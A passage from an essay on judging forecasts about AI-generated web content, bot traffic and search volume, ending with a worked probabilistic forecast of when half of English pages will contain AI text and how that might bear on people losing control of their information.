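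Shoup didn't explain what getting loose would involve. If he meant that anyone could use a model at least as capable as GPT-3, his condition has been met since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the rest of the forecast can be tested. If he meant a model that copies itself across the internet without permission, the condition has not been met, so the forecast can't be tested yet.

On the first reading, the forecast remains open until the end of 2030, but it would need an extraordinary change. Visokay and colleagues' estimate, the highest for the whole web, is that 24 pages in 100 contain AI text. If the other 76 stay online, the number of AI pages that would make up 99% of the total is:

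76 × 99 = 7,524

The number of AI-written pages would have to grow more than 300-fold in about four years. Writing them would cost little, but somebody would have to host them, and search engines and archives would have to keep collecting pages that hardly anyone reads. Graphite's finding that the machine-written share of new articles has been flat since early 2025 suggests that publishers already have little reason to produce more.

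### When bots overtook people

Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, appears to have erred in the opposite direction, by predicting too late a date. In March 2026, he told an audience at SXSW that bot traffic would overtake human traffic online by 2027. He reasoned that an AI agent visits many more sites than a person doing the same task, such as shopping for a camera. On 3 June, he announced that bots had already overtaken people. FlowingData's *Bot traffic surpasses human traffic* (2026) quotes his post, where he wrote that he first expected the crossing at the end of 2027, then revised his estimate to early 2027.

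Prince's later date was off by 0.7 years and his earlier one by 1.6 years, measured from the announcement and taking "early 2027" as mid-February. On a strict reading of "by 2027", he was right, since June 2026 comes before 2027.

But Cloudflare's own figures suggest that the crossing happened long before he forecast it. PPC Land's *AI crawlers now consume 4.2% of web traffic as internet grows 19%* gives the company's breakdown of requests for web pages in 2025. People made 43.5% of them, AI bots 4.2%, Google's crawler 4.5% and other bots 47.9%. Bots made about 56.5% in total, only one point less than the 57.5% given in Tom's Hardware's report on the June announcement, *'Bots have now passed human traffic online,' Cloudflare boss laments*.

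Bots seem to have led from the first weeks of 2025. Search Engine Journal reports that the human share started that year seven points below the share of non-AI bots alone. If people made *h*% of requests, those bots made (*h* + 7)%, and the two together can't exceed 100%:

h + (h + 7) ≤ 100, so h ≤ 46.5

The human share recovered somewhat but was still only 47% on 2 December. Unless Cloudflare changed its method in 2026, the bot majority Prince announced was not the first in page requests.

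Prince may have meant a broader measure, such as requests for every kind of file. FlowingData reports that bots made up only 30% of web traffic nine months before the announcement, which can't refer to the same count of pages. The figures also fluctuate widely. TechSpot's *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet* gives a bot share of about 56%, which had reached 62% within the previous week, and reports that Prince said bots overtook humans sometime in the last few months. That period could include the day in March when he made the forecast.

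Other companies' data give still other dates for when bots overtook people. VPN Central's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare's Web Page Traffic Data* cites a report by the security firm Imperva that put automated traffic at 51% in 2024, ahead of people for the first time in a decade. Bots had therefore also led more than ten years earlier. Thales, which owns Imperva, has since dated the recent crossing to 2023.

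There is also some doubt about which bots the forecast covered. Perez wrote in *Online bot traffic will exceed human traffic by 2027, Cloudflare CEO says* that AI bot traffic would exceed human traffic. The OECD's incident database entry, *Cloudflare CEO Predicts AI Bots Will Surpass Human Web Traffic by 2027* (2026), uses the same wording, but its summary is AI-generated. Prince's announcement in June, however, counted bots of every kind.

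| What counts as the crossing | When it happened | Error for "early 2027" | Error for "end of 2027" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prince's announcement | 3 June 2026 | 0.7 years | 1.6 years |
| All bots, in Cloudflare's published page requests | January 2025 or earlier | At least 2.1 years | At least 3.0 years |
| All bots, in Imperva's data | 2024 (taken as mid-year) | 2.6 years | 3.5 years |
| AI bots alone, in Cloudflare's page requests | No published crossing | Still open | Still open |

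The AI bot share would have to grow about tenfold from its 2025 average for AI bots alone to overtake people. This is possible, since visits that AI systems make on behalf of a user grew more than 15-fold during 2025, according to Cloudflare (2025). But the total bot share has hardly changed, so the published numbers don't show that agents caused the bot majority. In IBM's *The web's top user?*, company engineer Rynne Whitnah similarly notes that scrapers and search crawlers have long outnumbered people, and she calls the new figure a bit of a shift but "not a seismic one".

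Prince's mistake was therefore less about how fast things would change than about not specifying how to measure the change. He had better data than almost anyone, yet his company's published figures imply that the event he forecast had already happened.

### A 25% fall in search volume

In February 2024, the research firm Gartner predicted that "traditional search engine volume" would drop 25% by 2026 because people would turn to AI chatbots and other virtual agents. Marketing departments quoted the figure widely. The press release gave no starting year or data source. It also left unclear whether a Google search that produces an AI summary counts as traditional, a question that has become much more important since.

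The evidence is against the forecast if such searches count. The marketing researcher Rand Fishkin estimated that Google searches rose by about 22% in 2024, using browsing data from a panel of users tracked by the company Datos. Google said in 2025 that it was handling more than five trillion searches a year, and its parent company reported that people used its search engine more in the last quarter of 2025 than ever before. If volume rose by 22% in 2024 and then stayed flat, it would be at 122% of its 2023 level, whereas Gartner's forecast implies 75%.

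Google has an interest in these numbers. In a contrary sign, the Apple executive Eddy Cue testified in court in May 2025 that searches through Apple's Safari browser had fallen the previous month for the first time. Google replied that its total queries were still growing, including those from Apple devices. Neither company published enough data for outsiders to settle the matter.

Gartner assumed that each question to a chatbot would replace a search. Some do, but people also ask chatbots for things they would never have typed into a search engine, such as a draft of an awkward email. Search companies could also respond by putting AI answers into their own products. Publishers lost visits as a result, so a marketing manager who acted on the forecast may have prepared for roughly the right problem. But the forecast was probably wrong about both the direction and the size of the change in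 the number of searches.

### A story about 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like*, posted in August 2021, is the most detailed early forecast of AI propaganda. It narrates the coming years as though they had already happened, as realistically as he could. By the middle of the decade in his story, propagandists measure how audiences react and use the results to choose and write material that moves opinion. Big models are expensive, so small organisations use those of large companies, along with the views built into them. The internet divides into a few large territories controlled by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin, and most people rarely leave their own.

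In February 2025, Jonny Spicer published a grading of the story's claims for 2022 to 2024 and judged most of them at least partly correct. Many of those claims concerned AI technology and business, where he could compare them with released products. The claims about propaganda need more judgment:

| Claim | What has happened | A fair grade |
|---|---|---|
| AI learns from people's reactions how to change their opinions | Hackenburg and colleagues did this in experiments, and feeds have long learned from reactions to hold attention; no campaign has shown large effects | Partly right |
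| Rules against AI propaganda are a patchwork, and enforcement is poor | American states have different rules on AI advertisements, and only 27% of those found in the midterms carried a disclaimer | Right |
| The internet divides into a few ideological territories | China and Russia have walled off much of theirs, as they had begun to do before 2021; most people in the West still share the same large platforms and assistants | Mostly wrong in the West |

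Other graders could reasonably disagree, because the first claim is fully right if it concerns only what AI can do, but mostly wrong if it concerns what propagandists have achieved. Kokotajlo put no probabilities on these claims, so graders can't credit him for any uncertainty he had about the territories.

It would be unfair to count the scenario as wrong because some of it did not happen. If a story has ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of coming true, the chance that all ten do is about 11%. A scenario is more useful as a source of separate predictions, provided someone extracts them before the outcomes are known.

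### What each kind of argument leaves out

The 90% and 99% claims both relied on the argument that as AI makes content cheaper, people will produce so much more of it that human work becomes a tiny fraction. The predicted direction was right, and Schick deserves some credit for expecting synthetic media to spread when GPT-3 was new and few people had used it. But falling costs aren't enough to predict the size of the AI share, because a firm that can produce articles for almost nothing still needs readers. The argument works better for things that nobody needs to read, such as fake comments, because the buyer only wants a large number of them.

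Extending a trend at least starts from a measurement, but it leaves out whatever will change the trend. Graphite found that the machine-written share of new articles reached 36% a year after ChatGPT's launch. A straight line would have put it at 72% after two years, but it was 48%. FlowingData jokingly asked of Prince's figures whether bots would reach 90% next year, which shows how quickly people can turn two data points into a prediction.

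Scenarios can include reactions that trend lines leave out, such as new laws or a company's change of strategy. Kokotajlo could not have drawn his argument about small organisations borrowing large models from a trend line, because it is a causal claim. But a vivid story seems more likely than it is, and readers tend to remember the parts that came true.

Surveys of experts don't depend on one person's imagination, but they vary a lot in what they measure. In the World Economic Forum's annual risk survey, misinformation and disinformation ranked first over a two-year horizon in 2024 and 2025, then second in 2026. Respondents rate how severe a risk would be, not how likely it is to cause a particular harm by a particular date, so no event could show the ranking to be wrong. Commentators sometimes treat such rankings as forecasts anyway. The fall to second place may have happened because another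 risk overtook misinformation and disinformation, not because the experts became less worried about them.

The research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers more precise questions in 2023. About 86% thought that the spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, but this again measures worry. When asked for dates, the researchers gave answers that depended heavily on the wording. As a group, they gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every *task* by 2047, but that machines could fully automate every *occupation* only by 2116. The two events are nearly the same, so a gap of 69 years suggests that neither date reflects a settled view. AI researchers also aren't necessarily experts on newspapers or elections.

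The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, ran a tournament in 2022 that produced forecasts it could score. It compared specialists with "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier contests. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard that July, so the Brier scores were:

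superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95

specialists: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84

Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. One question is little evidence of either group's general ability, but the result is a useful warning against trusting forecasters based on their record in other fields. Nobody could have drawn that lesson from Gartner's press release, because the firm did not state how confident it was.

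Open platforms such as Metaculus make the most disciplined forecasts. Each question has written resolution criteria, anyone can take part, forecasts change as news arrives, and the site publishes how well past forecasts did. But the need for clear criteria leads writers to prefer questions about things they can count. One of the site's best-known questions, on when the first "weakly general" AI will appear, requires a system that can play the old video game Montezuma's Revenge, among other tests. A question can resolve clearly on such tests and still miss what people wanted to know. In this field, a question on the number of AI content farms would have the same problem, because the farms might have no readers.

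Forecasting platforms also work less well over long periods, because forecasters learn from their errors and lose points for them only once a question resolves. Someone making a forecast about 2050 will get no feedback for decades, and has little reason to research the question instead of copying the current average forecast.

### Forecasts about loss of control

The forecasts that can be checked concern articles, searches and page requests, which all measure the amount of machine activity. Forecasts about control itself are rarer, and none of the prominent ones can be judged true or false.

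AI Impacts came closest to asking a large group about loss of control over information ecosystems. It asked some researchers to estimate the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and their median answer was 5%. It asked others to estimate the chance that this would happen because people were unable to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. The second outcome is a special case of the first and can't be more likely, so naming a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine. Neither question concerned information ecosystems in particular.

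In 2023, Paul Christiano made a broader forecast, giving a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. This will be hard to judge because people will argue about when powerful AI was built, and there is no test for whether a future is irreversibly worse. The 15 to 20 years in Sahoo's simulation have no calendar start date.

Even a clearly worded forecast of permanent loss is hard to judge. It would be proved wrong if people recovered, but it can't be confirmed by any fixed date because they might still recover later. People who had lost the ability to notice errors would also struggle to judge whether the forecast had come true. A forecaster can avoid both difficulties by predicting a measurable loss over a fixed period, such as a one-third fall between 2027 and 2032 in the share of planted errors that newsroom staff catch without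 AI. Nobody seems to have published such a forecast.

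## Making a dated forecast, with a worked example

A forecaster can avoid most of the mistakes in the previous section by deciding what would count as an answer before calculating one. The example here is forecasting when half of English-only web pages will contain AI-generated or AI-edited text. This is a good example because researchers have published data to extrapolate and the share is rising fast, yet three ordinary ways of extrapolating give answers ranging from October 2027 to never.

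### Writing the resolution criteria

The criteria can borrow most of their definitions from Visokay and colleagues, whose estimates cover the pages in Common Crawl.

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Source | Their published estimates, or a later run of the code they have promised to release |
| Eligible pages | Pages with at least 500 characters of main text on which Common Crawl detected English and no other language |
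| AI text | Text that a language model generated or revised |
| Threshold | A central estimate of at least 50% in two consecutive crawls |
| Date | The midpoint of the first of those crawls |
| Revisions | The first edition to show the crossing settles the question |
| New detector | Its series counts only if it puts August 2026 within two points of the original estimate |
| Deadline | If no crawl up to the end of 2030 qualifies, the answer is "not by 2030"; if nobody publishes estimates that far, the question is void |

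The rule on revisions is necessary because each new edition will re-estimate the whole series. Visokay and colleagues fitted 17 versions of their model, and 16 of them put the English-only share in August 2026 between 32.2% and 33.6%. The other version assumed a constant share and fitted the data far worse. At the current rate of growth, the share would take about seven weeks to rise from 32.2% to 33.6%.

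Small changes in the definition can matter more. If the question also covered pages that mix English with another language, the share would start at about 28%, and a straight line would reach 50% seven months later.

The choice of source matters most. Pew Research Center found AI text on only 10% of English pages in July 2026. Its figure for .com addresses rose from 5.5% in the first half of 2025 to 9.4% a year later. A straight line through those two points reaches 50% in 2036, while the logistic curve described below reaches it in early 2030, so two forecasters who agree about the web could still give dates years apart.

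### Three curves through the same two points

Visokay and colleagues estimate that the English-only share was 32.8% on 13 August 2026 and had risen by 10.8 points a year since 19 January 2025. Those dates are 1.563 years apart, so the share at the start was:

32.8 − (10.8 × 1.563) = 15.9%

A straight line assumes that the share keeps rising by 10.8 points a year:

years to 50% = (50 − 32.8) / 10.8 = 1.59

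That gives mid-March 2028. Statistical uncertainty in the growth rate (10.5 to 11.2 points a year) moves the date only between late February and early April.

A logistic curve is S-shaped. It rises slowly at first, fastest at 50%, and then slowly again as it approaches 100%. New technologies often spread roughly this way, because early users influence later ones until few non-users remain. The curve takes equal steps in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the share with AI text divided by the share without it:

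January 2025: ln(15.9 / 84.1) = −1.67

August 2026: ln(32.8 / 67.2) = −0.72

The log-odds rose by 0.95 in 1.563 years, or about 0.61 a year. At 50% they are zero, so the remaining time is:

0.72 / 0.61 = 1.18 years

That gives October 2027.

The third curve treats the web as a stock that new pages gradually replace. If half of new pages contain AI text, the stock moves towards 50% at a speed that depends on how far it still has to go:

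ds/dt = k(0.5 − s)

Here *s* is the AI share of the stock, *ds/dt* is its change per year, and *k* is the rate at which pages turn over. The equation implies that the gap between the stock and 50% shrinks by the same proportion every year. It was 34.1 points in January 2025 and 17.2 points in August 2026, so:

k = ln(34.1 / 17.2) / 1.563 = 0.438

The gap halves about every 19 months but never closes completely, so the stock never reaches 50%.

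### The assumed ceiling

The three curves pass through the same two points, and differ mainly in where they can end up. The straight line has no ceiling (it would eventually pass 100%, which is impossible), the logistic curve has a ceiling of 100%, and the stock-and-flow curve has one of 50%. Replacing the 0.5 in the last equation with other ceilings, and fitting *k* again each time, changes the answer a great deal:

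| AI share of new pages | Pages that must turn over in a year | Stock reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35% | Never |
| 60% | 27% | November 2029 |
| 70% | 21% | March 2029 |
| 80% | 18% | December 2028 |
| 100% | 13% | September 2028 |

The 50% ceiling comes from Graphite, which counts articles written mostly by AI. The forecast question covers every page on which a model wrote or revised text, so its ceiling could be higher. For example, if a plumber writes his own page and has a chatbot tidy the grammar, the page would count towards the forecast question but not towards Graphite's figure.

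Some evidence suggests that this difference is small. Pangram found AI-assisted passages in only 1.9% of Graphite's articles, and another detector, GPTZero, labelled 6.4% as mixed. If those labels are right, adding lightly edited articles would not raise the ceiling much. But Graphite never tested the detectors on reworked drafts, so they could be missing many such articles. The ceiling could also be below 50%, since pages other than articles may use less AI. The Decoder reported a figure of 35% for new English-language websites, which suggests a lower ceiling.

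Measuring turnover would help settle this. With a 50% ceiling, about 35% of eligible pages would have to turn over in a year to match the observed growth. If only 20% did, new pages would have to be about 73% AI to produce the same growth. Researchers could measure turnover without a detector by checking which pages in one crawl were new since the crawl a year earlier.

### Which data from 2027 would separate the curves

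| Curve | February 2027 | August 2027 | Growth over the year to August 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock and flow, 50% ceiling | 36.2% | 38.9% | 6.1 points |
| Straight line | 38.2% | 43.6% | 10.8 points |
| Logistic | 39.8% | 47.2% | 14.4 points |

In February, neighbouring curves will be about two points apart, little more than the spread between versions of the model. By August, the gaps will be roughly four to five points, and an estimate near one of the three values would be strong evidence against the other two.

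The evidence so far counts somewhat against the fixed-flow model. With a 50% ceiling and constant turnover, growth has to slow as the stock fills up, from 14.9 points a year in January 2025 to 7.5 in August 2026. Yet growth in English-only pages rose from 6.7 points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 10.8 after that. This comparison is slightly biased against the model because the flow was still rising in 2023 and 2024. Pew Research Center's .com series is a better test because it includes the period when Graphite found the flow flat. It rose by 1.2 points between the first and second halves of 2025 and by 2.7 points in the following half-year, when growth should have slowed under the model.

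Faster turnover could also explain this acceleration, because the stock would approach the ceiling sooner but still could not pass it. The acceleration is therefore evidence that flow and turnover are not both constant, but it does not prove that the ceiling is above 50%.

Another check is to extend the curves back to February 2023, when the published growth rates imply an English-only share of about 3%. The logistic curve gives 5%, which is too high but possible, whereas the straight line gives −5%. This favours the logistic curve as a description of the early rise, though it doesn't show that the curve will continue to 100%.

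### When a detector imitates a trend

A rising false positive rate would look like growth in AI text. Suppose the true share stays at 32.8% and researchers correct for a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 4.5%, the rate Visokay and colleagues measured on English-only pages from before 2022. Each extra percentage point of false positives that they don't know about then adds:

(1 − 0.328) / (0.90 − 0.045) = 0.79 points

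The false positive rate would have to rise by nearly 14 points to look like a full year's growth of 10.8 points, which seems unlikely. But a rise of three points, perhaps because people had started to write like chatbots, would add 2.4 points, more than the gap between neighbouring curves in February 2027.

Such errors are hard to rule out. When Visokay and colleagues let the false positive rate drift freely in one version of their pilot, estimated AI text across all languages *declined* late in the series. The data were not enough to tell whether that version or the one in which the error rates changed once was correct.

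Falling sensitivity has the opposite effect. Suppose the true share reaches 50% but the detector now catches only 70% of AI text, because site owners have switched to newer models. It would flag:

(0.50 × 70%) + (0.50 × 4.5%) = 37.3%

Researchers who still assumed a sensitivity of 90% would then publish:

(37.3 − 4.5) / (90 − 4.5) = 38%

That is close to what the stock-and-flow curve predicts for August 2027, so researchers could easily mistake a failing detector for a ceiling. Rerunning the detector on pages from before 2022 would not reveal either problem, because the results would not change. Researchers need new texts of known origin every year, including some that people wrote under observation and some from the latest models. He and Govindan's detector entirely missed text from several of those models.

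The question resolves on a published estimate, so a forecaster should distinguish the probability for that estimate from the probability for the true share. The probabilities below are for the estimate.

### A probability for each year

To turn the curves into a forecast, the forecaster assigns a weight to each. The weights here are illustrative judgments. Levelling off near 50% has a weight of 25%, because the share among new articles has stayed near that level for five quarters. Most of the remaining weight is on faster patterns, because growth in the stock has sped up. Each row spreads its probability over several years to allow for errors in the data and changes in the web. The zeros are a simplification, and a real forecast should leave a little probability in every year.

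| Pattern | Weight | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Not by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic growth | 25% | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Straight line | 30% | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Levels off near 70% | 20% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Levels off near 50% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| Combined (illustration) | 100% | 21% | 36% | 14% | 7% | 22% |

For example, the combined probability for 2027 is:

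(25% × 60%) + (30% × 20%) = 21%

The forecast gives a 57% chance that the share will reach half by the end of 2028. A single date, such as March 2028, would hide the 22% chance that it won't reach half by the end of 2030.

The forecaster should choose in advance a rule for updating the weights on new data. Suppose the estimate for August 2027 is about 44%, and the forecaster had judged such a result 60% likely under the straight line, 20% under logistic growth, 20% if the share levels off near 70%, and 2% if near 50%. Multiplying each weight by its likelihood gives 18, 5, 4 and 0.5, which add up to 27.5. The straight line's new weight is 18 / 27.5, or 65%, and the weight on levelling off near 50% falls to 2%. The chance of no crossing by 2030 then drops from 22% to about 3%.

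### From half of pages to loss of control

People's ability to find and fix errors need not change when the share passes 50%. Many of the pages will have few readers, and some will contain only light editing. AI text is also not necessarily less accurate. The Decoder reports that Dolezal and colleagues found no significant link between the amount of AI text and claims that human checkers could refute, but they checked claims from only about 250 websites and could have missed a modest link.

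A forecast of loss of control needs further steps, a defined group, and a minimum duration. Suppose the question is whether, by the end of 2040, American adults will lose control of the information they read. One path to that outcome has four steps, and each probability below assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The 78% for production comes from the previous table, and the other probabilities are invented for illustration.

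| Step | Probability | Plausible range | Final answer across that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production: half of English-only pages contain AI text by the end of 2030 | 78% | 60% to 95% | 0.7% to 1.1% |
| Exposure: machines write most of what a panel of adults reads on screens by the end of 2035 | 40% | 20% to 70% | 0.5% to 1.6% |
| Influence: by then, that text has lastingly changed what many of them believe | 30% | 10% to 60% | 0.3% to 1.9% |
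| Failure to recover: people's ability to notice and correct errors declines for five years despite efforts to restore it | 10% | 2% to 50% | 0.2% to 4.7% |

Multiplying the four central values gives:

78% × 40% × 30% × 10% = 0.9%

Doubling any one of the probabilities doubles the forecast, so the most important step is the one with the largest ratio between its high and low values. Here that is failure to recover, with a ratio of 25, compared with only 1.6 for production. Even if it were certain that half of pages would contain AI text by 2030, the forecast would rise only to 1.2%. A forecaster with a month to work would learn much more from running a few switch-off exercises than from fitting a better curve.

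The range for production is narrow because researchers have measured production repeatedly. They have less evidence on exposure. In 2025, He and Govindan put 10,000 how-to questions to Bing and found that 13.6% of the sites they could classify in the results were mostly machine-written. At least one such site appeared in the top ten results for 44% of the questions, and these sites ranked only slightly lower than others. But search results don't show what people read, and how-to questions may attract more machine-written pages than most subjects do. Experiments on influence have mostly measured the effect of single conversations, and almost nobody has tested recovery.

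The 0.9% also covers only one path. People could lose control of some channels even if machines wrote only a small share of pages, for instance if forged evidence overwhelmed the courts. A full forecast would add the probabilities of such paths without counting any outcome twice.

### How correlated steps mislead

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. People often judge each step on its own, which can make the answer much too low.

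Suppose there is an 80% chance that institutions are robust and a 20% chance that they are fragile, and nobody yet knows which. The chance of the production step is 78% in either case, but the others differ:

| Step | Robust institutions | Fragile institutions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 30% | 80% | 40% |
| Influence | 20% | 70% | 30% |
| Failure to recover | 2% | 42% | 10% |

The averages match the probabilities used above, so a forecaster who judged each step separately would again get 0.9%. The correct calculation multiplies within each case first:

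robust: 30% × 20% × 2% = 0.12%

fragile: 80% × 70% × 42% = 23.5%

78% × [(80% × 0.12%) + (20% × 23.5%)] = 3.7%

The true answer is four times as high, because one underlying weakness makes every step more likely. If exposure and influence have already happened, institutions are probably fragile, so the chance that they fail to recover is 30% rather than 10%.

Correlation between steps can also be negative. Heavy exposure might alarm people into training staff and paying for reporters, which would make failure to recover less likely. Before choosing a probability for each step, a forecaster should therefore consider what the world would look like if all the earlier steps had happened.

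### Thresholds for changing the forecast

Listing in advance the results that would change a forecast makes those results harder to explain away later. The thresholds below are judgments. Evidence about the date should change the weights on the curves, and evidence about loss of control should change the probability of the relevant step.

| Measurement | Latest value | Forecast affected | Earlier or more likely if | Later or less likely if |
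|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-only pages with AI text (Visokay and colleagues) | 32.8%, August 2026 | Date | At least 46% in August 2027 | At most 40% in August 2027 |
| New articles written mostly by AI (Graphite) | 49.9%, early 2026 | Date | At least 55% for four quarters | At most 45% for four quarters |
| Eligible pages that turn over in a year | Not measured | Date | Below 20%, which implies a high ceiling | Above 35%, which implies a ceiling below 50% |
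| Detector's sensitivity to text from the newest models | Varies by detector | Date | Above 90%, so that a levelling-off would be real | Below 70%, which delays the published date but not the true one |
| Mostly machine-written sites in Bing's how-to results (He and Govindan) | 13.6%, 2025 | Loss of control (exposure) | At least 40% by 2030 | Still below 15% in 2030, using a detector that recognises new models |
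| People who call AI their main source of news | 1%, 2026 | Loss of control (exposure) | At least 10% by 2030 | Still below 3% in 2030 |
| Shift in opinion after a year of regular use of one assistant | No trial yet | Loss of control (influence) | At least 5 points, lasting six months after use stops | Below 1 point |
| Planted errors that staff catch without AI | No series yet | Loss of control (failure to recover) | Falls by a third in five years and keeps falling after retraining | Recovers within two years of a fall |
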